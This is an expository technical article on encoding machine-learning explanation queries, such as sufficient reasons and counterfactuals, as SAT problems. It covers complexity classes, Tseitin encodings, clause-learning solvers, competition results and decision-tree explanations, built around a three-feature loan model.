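# Reducing interpretability queries to SAT solving

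## Explanation queries, complexity classes and reductions

A trained machine-learning model is a function from an input, which is a list of feature values, to an output. Some questions about why a model gave a particular output can therefore be stated precisely as questions about that function. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan, we can ask which of the applicant's details were enough by themselves for the refusal, or what smallest change to the application would have led to approval. A precisely stated question of this kind is called an explanation query, or query for short. Exact answers are useful because, as Marques-Silva (2022) notes in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, popular approximate methods can return an explanation that fits an approved loan application as well as a declined one.

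Researchers have proved that answering explanation queries exactly is NP-hard for many kinds of model, and hardly anyone expects a program that solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. The satisfiability problem of propositional logic (SAT) is also NP-hard, but after decades of engineering, programs called SAT solvers can often handle very large cases. Whether a SAT solver can also find an explanation depends on the query's complexity class, which NP-hardness alone does not determine.

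### Queries about a model with three features

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define a model as a function that takes n features, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. This Boolean setting leaves out models that take real numbers as they come, though a threshold ("income above 30,000") turns a number into a feature of the right kind. Take a loan model with three features: x1 is 1 if the applicant owns a house, x2 is 1 if there is a guarantor, and x3 is 1 if there is a regular income. The model is

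f(x1, x2, x3) = x3 AND (x1 OR x2)

so the output is 1, an approval, for anyone with an income and some form of security. An applicant who has all three, the input (1,1,1), gets an approval.

A partial input fixes some features and leaves the rest open. For example, (1,?,1) leaves the second feature open, and filling it in gives two completions, (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). Each additional open feature doubles the number of completions.

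A sufficient reason is a set of the input's own feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. Equivalently, every completion of the partial input that keeps only those values has the original output. For (1,1,1), income plus house is a sufficient reason, since both completions of (1,?,1) have the output 1. Income plus guarantor is another. Income alone is not, because (0,0,1) has the output 0. The whole input is always a sufficient reason but is useless as an explanation, so people look for small sufficient reasons.

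A sufficient reason can be small in two senses. It is subset-minimal if removing any value leaves a set that is no longer sufficient, and it is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer values. For (1,1,1), both pairs are subset-minimal and smallest. The two notions differ for (0,0,0), an applicant with no house, guarantor or income, whom the model refuses. The missing income is enough for the refusal, so x3 = 0 is a sufficient reason with one value. The pair x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 is also sufficient, and neither value can be removed, because the model approves any applicant who has an income and either a house or a guarantor. This pair is therefore subset-minimal but not smallest.

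Terminology varies between papers. A sufficient reason of any size is also called a "weak abductive explanation", and a subset-minimal one is also called a "prime implicant explanation", but some authors use "sufficient reason" only for the subset-minimal kind. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) also uses the term "minimum-cardinality explanation" for a full input that has the same output as the original, has 1s only where the original does, and has as few 1s as possible. This is different from a smallest sufficient reason. For (0,0,0), the minimum-cardinality explanation is (0,0,0) itself, whereas the smallest sufficient reason is x3 = 0.

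A counterfactual is a changed input that receives a different output. The input (1,1,1) has five, since f returns 0 on five of the eight possible inputs. The nearest is (1,1,0), which removes only the income. Removing both the house and the guarantor gives (0,0,1), another counterfactual, two changes away.

Complexity theory deals mostly with yes/no questions, whereas finding the smallest sufficient reason or the nearest counterfactual is an optimization problem. Such a problem is usually turned into yes/no questions by adding a bound k: does this input have a sufficient reason with at most k values? Is there a counterfactual with at most k changes? For the sufficient reasons of (1,1,1), the answer is no at k = 1 and yes at k = 2, so the smallest has two values. With 100 features there are 101 possible sizes, and binary search finds the smallest with at most seven questions. A fast method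 for finding the optimum would also answer the yes/no question quickly, since the optimum can be compared with k. So, as Barceló and colleagues note, if the yes/no version is hard, finding the optimum is hard too. Subset-minimality needs no bound, since it compares a sufficient reason only with its own subsets.

### The classes P, NP, coNP and Sigma-2

P contains the yes/no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as the square or cube. The input size for a query includes the model's description, which for a neural network includes every digit of every weight.

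NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. The query about whether a counterfactual with at most k changes exists is in NP whenever the model runs in polynomial time. The certificate is the changed input, which the program checks by counting the changes, running the model on it, and comparing the outputs. The difficulty is in finding the certificate, which the definition does not address. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve the problem in polynomial time doesn't need a certificate.

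coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. Suppose someone proposes a set of feature values and the query is whether it is a sufficient reason. One completion with the wrong output is enough to refute the proposal. A "yes" has no equally obvious short proof. If the model has 100 features and the proposal fixes 10 of them, 90 stay open, and there are 2^90 completions, more than 10^27.

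Sigma-2, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains the problems of the form "there is a choice such that for all responses a fast check succeeds". The query about a sufficient reason with at most k values has this form: there is a set of at most k values such that, for all completions, the output stays the same. Barceló and colleagues use an equivalent definition, in which Sigma-2 is what NP would contain if the checking program could also call, in a single step, a subroutine that solves NP problems. Sigma-2 is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". NP and coNP are at the first level. Most complexity theorists believe that the levels are all different, but nobody has proved it.

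The wording of a query gives only an upper limit on its complexity, because the type of model can make part of the question easy. In a decision tree, a fast program can test a proposed sufficient reason without listing completions, by checking whether the fixed values still allow the input to reach a leaf with the opposite output. This test replaces the "for all" part of the query and leaves only the "there is" part, so asking whether a sufficient reason with at most k values exists falls from Sigma-2 to NP.

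### Reductions and the Cook–Levin theorem

SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Solvers usually take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A CNF formula is an "and" of clauses, each clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The loan model is a CNF formula with two clauses, (x3) and (x1 OR x2). It is satisfiable, for instance by (1,0,1). Adding the clause (NOT x3) would make it unsatisfiable. SAT is in NP, with the satisfying assignment as the certificate.

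A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast program that turns every case of A into a case of B with the same yes/no answer. Proving it correct requires showing that if the original case has a "yes" answer, so does the translated one, and vice versa. Any program that solves B can then be used to solve A by translating each case first.

Audemard and colleagues have an example short enough to follow in full. It goes from SAT to the query whether an input has any counterfactual at all. Start with a CNF formula over the variables x1 to x(n−1), and call it α. Add one fresh variable, xn, and build the model

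ρ = α AND (NOT x1 OR NOT x2 OR ... OR NOT xn).

Every feature of the input is 1, so the added clause is false and the output is 0. A counterfactual must therefore be an input with output 1. Any such input makes α true, so a counterfactual exists only if α is satisfiable. Conversely, if an assignment makes α true, setting xn to 0 makes the added clause true as well, so the output is 1 and a counterfactual exists. The fresh variable xn is needed because α might be true only when all of its own variables are 1, and without xn the added clause would rule that assignment out. The translation adds one variable and one clause.

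The example uses a program for counterfactuals to solve SAT. Finding counterfactuals with a SAT solver requires a reduction in the opposite direction, which the Cook–Levin theorem provides for every problem in NP. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Cook showed how to convert any instance of such a problem into a CNF formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is "yes". Leonid Levin independently reached an equivalent result in the Soviet Union.

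Cook describes the run of the certificate checker in logic. He treats the checker as a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite list of internal states. If the machine halts within T steps, its head never moves beyond square T, so a finite table can hold its entire history. Cook encodes this table with three kinds of variables. One kind is true when square s holds symbol i at step t, another when the machine is in state i at step t, and the third when the head is on square s at step t. With ℓ symbols and r states, that makes ℓT² + rT + T² variables. The clauses exclude every table that is not the history of a successful run. Some force the head to be on exactly one square, each square to hold exactly one symbol, and the machine to be in exactly one state at each step. Others fix the starting position, make each step follow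 from the one before by the machine's rules, and require an accepting state at some point.

The starting position includes the certificate. The clauses fix the squares that hold the case itself, such as the model, the input and the bound k, but leave the certificate's squares open, so its bits are free variables. A satisfying assignment contains a certificate and a record of the checker accepting it, so one can read the counterfactual directly from the assignment. Cook wrote instead of machines that may guess as they run, which is equivalent. The formula is polynomial in the size of the case because T is.

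Cook's notion of reduction was broader than the one above. It allowed a machine to query an oracle, a subroutine that answers instantly, any number of times and use the answers freely, although his proof needs only a single formula. Such a machine can turn a "no" into a "yes", so this notion does not distinguish NP from coNP. For yes/no problems, complexity theorists now mostly require a reduction to translate each instance into a single instance with the same answer. Audemard and colleagues keep the older notion for their hardness proofs because several of their queries call for an object or a number rather than a yes/no answer. The distinction between NP and coNP matters little to anyone with a solver, who can check a proposed sufficient reason by translating the opposite question, whether some completion has the wrong output, and reading "unsatisfiable" as "yes, it suffices".

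### Membership in NP and NP-hardness

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A query in NP reduces to SAT, so it can be encoded as a formula and given to a SAT solver. To prove that a query is NP-hard, one reduces SAT or another NP-hard problem to it. Such a proof is a reason to expect no fast exact algorithm for the query.

The proofs of membership and hardness are also separate. Barceló and colleagues prove that the query about a counterfactual with at most k changes is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks with one or more hidden layers of neurons. They prove membership in one sentence, by guessing the changed input and checking it. They prove hardness by reducing from Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing at most k nodes of a graph so that every edge has a chosen end. The reduction uses a formula with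 one variable for each node and, for each edge, a clause that is true when at least one end is chosen. They build a network that computes this formula and take the input in which every feature is 0, so changing a feature to 1 corresponds to choosing a node. A counterfactual with at most k changes exists exactly when a cover with at most k nodes does.

The construction in that proof turns Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, into neural networks. An encoding for a solver has to turn the neural network into a formula, and the hardness proof doesn't help with that. Papers on the complexity of explanation tend to focus on hardness and cover membership in only a line or two, although a reader who wants to use a solver depends entirely on the membership argument.

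A query's NP-hardness does not show that a SAT solver can handle it, even though SAT is also NP-hard, because NP-hardness is only a lower limit on difficulty. The halting problem, whether a given program ever stops, is NP-hard, and no program decides it. Queries about the inside of neural networks include less extreme cases. There, a circuit is a subset of the neurons with the connections among them, and it is sufficient if, run alone, it gives the network's output. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding a sufficient circuit of bounded size for a single given input is NP-complete, and infer that efficient transformations into SAT exist. The inference is sound because NP-completeness includes membership in NP. They also study necessary circuits, sets of at most k neurons that share a neuron with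 every sufficient circuit, and prove that finding one is NP-hard and in Sigma-2. These results do not imply that the query can be translated into a single polynomial-size formula.

Hardness and membership in a complexity class are easy to confuse, as Adolfi and colleagues' discussion of circuit ablation shows. Circuit ablation is the search for a few neurons whose removal changes the output. They write that the local version (one input) and the global version (all inputs) are both NP-hard, then that "these problems" are NP-complete, and that this opens up practical options. But their summary of results lists only the local version as NP-complete, and lists the global version as NP-hard and in Sigma-2. The summary is the safer guide because it records membership separately. If it is right, the practical options apply only to the local version.

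The results of Barceló and colleagues provide a concrete query for each class. In the table, a perceptron is a model that compares one weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

| Yes/no query | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a counterfactual with at most k changes? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
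| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | P | Sigma-2-complete |

Both NP-complete entries have polynomial encodings into SAT, and so does the complement of the coNP-complete entry. The entries in P have them too, but these problems can be solved in polynomial time without SAT. The Sigma-2-complete entry has no polynomial encoding into SAT unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that its levels coincide.

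The decision-tree column also shows that finding a smallest sufficient reason can be harder than finding a subset-minimal one. Audemard and colleagues tested nine queries on decision trees and found that fast algorithms exist for all nine. This is consistent with the NP-complete entry because their list includes the subset-minimal sufficient reason but not the smallest one.

An NP-complete query can still be solvable in practice. NP-completeness describes how hard a problem is in the worst case, so it doesn't determine how well a solver will do on the formula that comes from a particular model. Marques-Silva lists the belief that computationally hard problems can't be solved at large scale among the common misconceptions in machine learning, and points to solvers that routinely decide formulas with millions of variables.

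### From gates to clauses

The Cook–Levin construction proves that an encoding exists, but that encoding is too large for practical use. A checker that runs for 1,000 steps is very short for a computer program. To keep the head on one square at a time, the construction needs one long clause per step, plus a clause for each of the 499,500 pairs of squares. Over all the steps, that is about 500 million clauses, none of which encode the model. Practical encodings represent the model and the check as a Boolean circuit instead of a Turing machine, and translate the circuit gate by gate.

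The standard translation bears the name of the logician Grigori Tseitin. It gives the output of each gate a variable of its own and adds clauses that exclude every wrong value. For an AND gate, c = a AND b, there are three ways to go wrong. The output c may be 1 although a is 0, or 1 although b is 0, or it may be 0 although a and b are both 1. One clause excludes each:

- (NOT c OR a)
- (NOT c OR b)
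- (c OR NOT a OR NOT b)

An OR gate with two inputs also takes three clauses. A NOT gate takes two, or none if the encoder uses the negated literal instead. Once the circuit's inputs are set, the clauses determine the value of every gate, so the satisfying assignments correspond one to one with the inputs that pass the check.

The extra variables keep the formula small. Multiplying out (a1 AND b1) OR (a2 AND b2) OR ... OR (an AND bn) into CNF without new variables gives 2^n clauses, one for every way of picking one variable from each pair. Tseitin's translation needs three clauses for each AND gate, n + 1 for the OR gate, and one to set the final output to 1, for a total of 4n + 2. For 20 pairs, that is 82 clauses instead of 1,048,576.

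The loan model has two gates, a = x1 OR x2 and c = x3 AND a. To find out whether (1,1,1) has a counterfactual with at most one change, the encoder writes:

- for the OR gate: (NOT x1 OR a), (NOT x2 OR a), (NOT a OR x1 OR x2)
- for the AND gate: (NOT c OR x3), (NOT c OR a), (c OR NOT x3 OR NOT a)
- for a different output: (NOT c)
- for at most one change: (x1 OR x2), (x1 OR x3), (x2 OR x3)

The last group allows at most one change because the original values are all 1, so changing two would make both variables in one of its clauses 0. The only assignment that satisfies all ten clauses is x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0, a = 1, c = 0. Its first three values are the nearest counterfactual, (1,1,0). For k = 0, the last group becomes (x1), (x2), (x3), and the formula is unsatisfiable.

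The same gate clauses can be reused for other queries. The check for whether income and house together are a sufficient reason keeps the gate clauses and (NOT c) but replaces the last group with (x1) and (x3). The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when some completion of these two values gives the wrong output. No such completion exists, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable" and the pair is sufficient. Without (x1), the solver would find x1 = x2 = 0, an applicant with an income and no security, so income alone is not sufficient.

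Enforcing the bound k by listing forbidden combinations, as in the last group, takes one clause for every set of k + 1 features, which is more than 10^14 clauses for 100 features and k = 10. For larger models, encoders therefore add a small Boolean circuit that counts the changes and compares the total with k. They translate its gates like all the others, which keeps the formula polynomial in size for every k.

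## How SAT solvers work and how far their success reaches

A person can solve the ten clauses of the loan example by hand. A model with 100 features has 2^100 possible inputs, so a solver has to rule out nearly all of them without trying them one by one. Most leading solvers do this with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in their solver GRASP in the 1990s.

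### Conflict-driven clause learning

Take a formula with five variables and five clauses:

1. (NOT p OR NOT r OR s)
2. (NOT r OR t)
3. (NOT s OR NOT t)
4. (NOT q OR r OR s)
5. (q OR r)

The solver starts with a guess, called a decision. Suppose it sets p = 1. One literal of clause 1 is now false, but two are still open, so nothing follows. It then decides q = 1, and again nothing follows. Its third decision is r = 1. Now only t can make clause 2 true and only s can make clause 1 true, so both must be 1. This step, in which a clause with one open literal forces a value, is called unit propagation. Both literals of clause 3 are now false, which is a conflict.

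The solver then uses the resolution rule to work out which decisions led to the conflict. If one clause contains x and another contains NOT x, at least one of their other literals must be true, and those literals form a new clause. Clause 3 contains NOT s and clause 1 contains s, so they give (NOT p OR NOT r OR NOT t). Resolving this with clause 2 removes t and leaves (NOT p OR NOT r). The solver adds this learned clause to the formula. The learned clause follows from the original clauses, so it removes no solutions, but it excludes every assignment with p = r = 1, which is a quarter of all assignments.

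The learned clause doesn't contain q, so the solver jumps back over that decision to p = 1. There the learned clause forces r = 0, clause 5 forces q = 1, clause 4 forces s = 1 and clause 3 forces t = 0, which makes all five clauses true. A solver without learning would have undone only r = 1. In a larger formula, it could try thousands of combinations of values for q and other variables and reach the same conflict between p and r each time. If a conflict arises when no decisions are left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

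Much of the speed comes from engineering. In *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues trace several techniques to Chaff, a solver from 2001. Chaff watches only two literals in each clause and does not check the clause until one of them becomes false, which speeds up propagation. It also tends to branch on variables that took part in recent conflicts. Later solvers simplify the formula before and during the search, and restart often, dropping all decisions but keeping learned clauses.

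### What a solver returns besides yes or no

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns a satisfying assignment, and the user can check the counterfactual it contains by running the model on that input. This check also catches encoding mistakes that produce a "counterfactual" the model classifies the same way as the original input.

When a formula is unsatisfiable, the solver can report which parts of it conflict. For explanations, the useful way to do this is to solve under assumptions, which are values that the solver sets as its first decisions and can drop afterwards. Take the applicant (0,0,0), whom the loan model refuses. The formula consists of the six gate clauses and the clause (c), which requires approval. The assumptions are the applicant's values, x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0. Before the solver sets any of them, (c) forces x3 = 1 and a = 1. Once the solver sets x1 = 0, the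 clause (NOT a OR x1 OR x2) forces x2 = 1, which contradicts the second assumption. The solver traces the contradiction back to the assumptions x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 and returns them.

An unsatisfiable core is a set of assumptions that contradicts the formula. Here the core is a sufficient reason, because no completion of these two values leads to an approval. Which core the solver returns depends on the order of the assumptions. If it had started with x3 = 0, it would have returned that value alone, which is the smallest sufficient reason. A core can also contain unnecessary values. To make it subset-minimal, the user removes one value at a time and solves again, restoring the value only if the formula becomes satisfiable.

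This takes many calls on almost the same formula, and assumptions reduce the computation they need. Every learned clause follows from the formula alone, whatever the solver assumed, so it remains valid in the next call. The solver has to analyse a conflict inside the model only once, even if the user tests a hundred candidate reasons.

*Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) sets out the correspondence in general. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal unsatisfiable subsets of the assumptions. Changes to the input correspond to minimal correction subsets. A minimal correction subset is a subset-minimal set of assumptions whose removal makes the formula satisfiable, and it corresponds to features that can change the output if they change together. The refused applicant has two such subsets, income with house and income with guarantor. Every minimal correction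 subset shares a feature with every subset-minimal sufficient reason. An algorithm that has found all the sets of one kind can use them to compute all the sets of the other. Algorithms for finding both kinds existed long before anyone applied them to explanations.

A user can find the nearest counterfactual with MaxSAT instead of trying one bound k after another. A MaxSAT formula has hard clauses, which must all be true, and soft clauses, as many of which as possible should be true. For the refused applicant, the gate clauses and (c) are hard, and (NOT x1), (NOT x2) and (NOT x3) are soft. At most one soft clause can be true, so the nearest counterfactual changes two features. Many MaxSAT solvers call a SAT solver repeatedly and use the cores it returns. A smallest sufficient reason is a smallest core, which is harder to find than a nearest counterfactual. Finding one becomes a MaxSAT problem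 only for models such as decision trees, where a short formula can express that a set of values is sufficient.

Solvers can support the claim that an explanation is the smallest with a proof that no smaller one exists. If there is a counterfactual with seven changes and the formula for six is unsatisfiable, the solver can write its learned clauses to a file, ending with a clause that has no literals and so can't be true. A checker then goes through the file to confirm the clauses. To confirm (NOT p OR NOT r) in the earlier example, it sets p = r = 1, propagates, and reaches a conflict without making a decision. Checkers are much simpler programs than solvers, and some have been formally proved correct. If the solver instead runs out of time on the formula for six changes, the user still has a valid counterfactual but doesn't know whether it is the nearest.

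The proof concerns only the formula. If an encoder leaves out part of the model or adds a clause that is too strong, the formula can become unsatisfiable by mistake, and the checker will still accept the proof. This matters in practice, since Marques-Silva cites work that found bugs in publicly available explanation tools.

### Competition results

The SAT Competition runs solvers on the same formulas with the same time limit. The 2025 competition used 400 formulas and a limit of 5,000 seconds each (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). The best solver on a single processor core, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of them, or 82%. The best parallel solver, MallobSat, solved 337 in at most 1,000 seconds each. An answer of "unsatisfiable" counted only if a checker confirmed the proof within 45,000 seconds. Codel and colleagues say that checking usually takes about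 as long as solving.

The percentage of formulas solved in 2026 is harder to determine. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the group behind the winning parallel solver, lists 276 formulas solved by the best sequential solver within 5,000 seconds. The group's own solver solved 300 with 32 cores within 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores within 200 seconds. The report doesn't give the total number of formulas, but SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* had announced between 300 and 600, so the best sequential solver could have solved anywhere from 46% to 92%.

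None of these results include formula sizes. Marques-Silva describes formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses as routine. In 2025, several runs crashed because some formulas were too big to read into the available memory. The share solved also doesn't show how often solvers succeed on formulas in general, because participants have to submit their own formulas and the organizers want challenging ones. Easy formulas are therefore scarce, and a participant's favourite problems can be common.

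Running old and new solvers on the same computers is a better way to measure progress. Biere, Fleury and colleagues did this in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (2024), using 2.1 GHz processors and patching the old programs so they would compile. Each set below has 400 formulas, and the time limit was again 5,000 seconds.

| Solver | Solved, 2022 formulas | Solved, 2023 formulas |
|---|---|---|
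| GRASP (1997) | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff (2001) | 47 | 87 |
| MiniSat (2006) | 147 | 125 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 205 | 176 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 266 | 256 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 284 | 223 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 272 | 285 |

Better hardware can't account for these gains. Biere and colleagues were arguing against the view that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. They name Sakallah and Marques-Silva, who wrote GRASP, as notable proponents of that view. In their 2023 paper, Biere and colleagues concede that they all have a stake in the competition as participants or organizers, and that developers tune new solvers on formulas from earlier years. But the newer solvers also did better on formulas from 2002 and 2011, so tuning is unlikely to explain most of the progress.

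The last three rows of the table are less reassuring, because they suggest that a solver's ranking on one collection of formulas is a poor guide to its ranking on the next. Kissat-MAB beats CaDiCaL by 18 formulas on the 2022 set and loses to it by 33 on the 2023 set. The 2023 winner had a new way of adding variables to shorten constraints of the form "at most one of these is true". Biere and colleagues suspect that some teams had submitted formulas that benefit from such techniques, and ask whether this caused a large bias.

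The results in the table also may not apply to explanation algorithms, because the competition gives a solver each formula once, while many of these algorithms solve hundreds of variants of one formula. The evidence on repeated solving is mixed. Biere and colleagues cite a comparison on MaxSAT problems, where the solver also runs repeatedly. The competition winners of 2016 to 2020 did no better than MiniSat in that comparison, except on two families of formulas. In a later study of a different repeated task, finding the literals that are true in every satisfying assignment, CaDiCaL did much better than MiniSat.

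### Solvers written by language models

Since 2025, language models have done part of the engineering. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of five solvers from 2024 and let them rewrite it over 70 cycles, testing its speed only on the 2024 formulas. On the 2025 formulas, which the agents had not seen, the best version solved 347 and the official winner solved 334. Yu and colleagues ran both solvers on their own computers, where the winner did slightly better than its official 327, and their solver was not a competition entry. They describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists one of those winners, AE-Kissat-MAB, among the solvers whose code language models helped to optimize.

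Green and colleagues gave up on building one solver that is good at everything. They sorted competition formulas by origin into 189 families and had a coding agent write a new solver from scratch for each family. The agent could train on 80% of a family's formulas, and the solver was tested on the other 20%. Including the time to check the results, the new solvers were on average five times as fast as the best of four earlier competition winners on the same family. They matched or beat that winner on 64% of the families, and each took about an hour and a half and $37 to produce. Green and colleagues also report that a general solver built from more than a hundred prototypes won "the SAT track" in 2026. They probably mean the ranking for satisfiable formulas, since SAtRes lists a different solver as the overall sequential winner.

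Many of the specialized solvers are fast because they recover structure that the encoding hid. One detects formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and refutes them by counting rows. Explaining thousands of outputs of one model also produces a family of closely related formulas, so a specialized solver might suit explanation queries. But good performance on the held-out fifth of a solver's own family is not evidence that it would do well on other families.

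### Formulas that defeat clause learning

CDCL derives every clause it learns by resolution, so a run that ends in "unsatisfiable" contains a resolution proof. A lower bound on the length of such proofs is therefore a lower bound on the solver's running time, as *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) notes. For some short formulas, every resolution proof is exponentially long, so CDCL takes exponential time on them however well it chooses its decisions.

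The classic case is the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes if each hole takes only one. The formula has a variable for each pair of pigeon and hole. One clause per pigeon puts it in some hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons keeps the pair from sharing that hole. With 20 holes there are 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, which is tiny by competition standards. A person can see the answer at once by counting, but resolution has no short way to count, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs for these formulas grow exponentially with n.

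A solver can avoid this limit by going beyond resolution. It can introduce new variables, as the 2023 winner did, or add clauses that exclude rearrangements of the same solution, such as swapping two pigeons. The 2026 sequential winner includes a tool that adds such clauses. These techniques work when the solver can detect the pattern in the clauses, but mixing the counting with other constraints in the encoding may hide it.

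Parity constraints cause similar trouble. Suppose exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, exactly one of x2 and x3, and exactly one of x1 and x3. Adding the three statements modulo 2 gives 0 = 1, so they contradict each other. With three variables, CDCL detects the contradiction immediately, but Green and colleagues note that larger systems can require exponentially large refutations. Gaussian elimination, the school method for linear equations, solves such systems in polynomial time. However, it can't handle clauses that are not linear equations, and a solver that uses it must first find the equations in the CNF.

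The evidence for multiplication is practical. Anyone can encode a multiplier as a Boolean circuit, fix its output to a given number and ask a solver for the inputs, which are two factors of that number. For the 2,048-bit numbers common in RSA encryption, the circuit needs a few million gates. The resulting formula is no larger than many that solvers handle routinely, but if they could solve it, RSA would be broken.

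Random formulas can be hard even though they have no pattern. If every clause has three randomly chosen literals, a formula is almost certainly satisfiable below about 4.27 clauses per variable and almost certainly unsatisfiable above that. The hardest formulas of a given size are near that ratio. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random unsatisfiable formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs.

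### Why solvers succeed on industrial formulas

Industrial formulas, such as those from chip verification, can have thousands of times as many variables as these hard cases and still be easy to solve. Researchers have looked for a measurable property that sets industrial formulas apart. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers* (Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi, 2020) surveys these attempts.

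One possible explanation for solvers' success is that formulas have small backdoors. A backdoor is a set of variables whose values, once fixed, let a fast method such as unit propagation solve the rest of the formula. If a backdoor has 20 variables, trying about a million assignments is enough, however large the formula is. In a formula made from a model, the features always form a backdoor, since fixing them determines every gate. But with 100 features, this guarantees only that trying all inputs is enough. Backdoors also don't explain the industrial cases well. According to *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and backdoor size correlates only weakly with running time.

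Treewidth is another candidate explanation. It measures how far a formula is from being tree-like when viewed as a graph that connects any two variables sharing a clause. Some algorithms provably solve formulas of small treewidth quickly. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) rejects this explanation too, because industrial formulas often have large treewidth and solvers are still fast on them.

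Community structure fits the data better. A formula has good community structure when its variables fall into clusters, with many clauses inside each cluster and few between them. Industrial formulas have much more of this structure than random ones, and *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports earlier work that found a moderate correlation with running time. However, *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT remains NP-hard on formulas with good community structure. For example, a formula made of many separate copies of one hard formula has nearly perfect clusters but is at least as hard as a single copy. A refined version of the measure, which looks for clusters within clusters, tracks running time more closely, but the proofs about it rest on assumptions that *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies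 and Proofdoors* calls unrealistic.

None of these properties both describes industrial formulas well and comes with a usable guarantee. A correlation across old competition formulas also can't predict how a solver will do on a family that was not among them, so in practice people find out by running the solver.

Some formulas made from models are probably easy to solve, and others hard. A decision tree turns into short chains of implications, which suit unit propagation. In a neural network, each neuron typically takes a weighted sum over the whole previous layer, so the formula may have no clusters for a solver to find. Weighted sums and the bound k in a query about a smallest explanation also involve counting, which is what makes the pigeonhole formulas hard. But the weights of a trained network are constants, so the formula mostly has to multiply unknown numbers by known ones, which is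 easier than factoring.

Success so far has varied by type of model. Marques-Silva credits careful encodings and MaxSAT solvers with making fairly complex ensembles of models explainable, but he reports no observable improvement in computing subset-minimal sufficient reasons for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019. Solvers improved considerably over the same period. The assumption that formulas made from a model resemble those on which solvers do well therefore needs to be tested separately for each type of model.

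## The smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time. It starts at the root and follows the branch for each feature's value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Many people regard trees as the easiest models to interpret, because the path that an input takes already looks like an explanation. The loan model x3 AND (x1 OR x2), where x1 is a house, x2 a guarantor and x3 an income, fits into a tree with four tests and five leaves:

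- Node A, the root, tests x1. A 1 leads to node B and a 0 to node C.
- Node B tests x3. A 1 leads to leaf L1 (approve) and a 0 to leaf L2 (refuse).
- Node C tests x2. A 1 leads to node D and a 0 to leaf L3 (refuse).
- Node D tests x3. A 1 leads to leaf L4 (approve) and a 0 to leaf L5 (refuse).

The values on an input's path are always a sufficient reason, since every completion of them follows the same path. But some of them may be unnecessary. The applicant (0,1,1) goes through A, C and D to an approval, which tests all three values, but the guarantor and the income are enough with or without a house. The smallest sufficient reason can also include values that are not on the path. The applicant (0,0,0) goes through A and C to a refusal, and the smallest sufficient reason is the missing income, which this path does not test.

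### Subset-minimal and smallest reasons

The deletion algorithm that shrinks an unsatisfiable core one value at a time can also find a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree, without a solver. It starts with all the input's values and tries removing each in turn. To check whether the remaining values are sufficient, it walks down the tree, following the input's branch at features it has kept and both branches at features it has removed, and looks for a leaf whose output differs from the input's. If it finds one, it restores the value it just removed. Each walk visits each node at most once, and n features need n walks.

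The algorithm works because adding values to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient. If the algorithm couldn't drop a value earlier, it can't drop that value later, when fewer others remain. And if it can't drop any single value, it can't drop a group of values either.

As with cores, the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to remove features. For (0,0,0), trying x3 first leaves x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, whereas trying x1 first leaves only x3 = 0. The algorithm does not identify the best order.

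For each leaf with the wrong output, we can list the features on which its path disagrees with the input. For (1,1,1), the lists are {x3} for L2, {x1, x2} for L3, and {x1, x3} for L5. Keeping the input's value for any feature on a leaf's list blocks that leaf, and a set of values is sufficient if it blocks every wrong leaf. A smallest sufficient reason is therefore a smallest set that shares a feature with every list. For arbitrary lists, finding such a set is the hitting set problem, another form of Set Cover, which is NP-hard.

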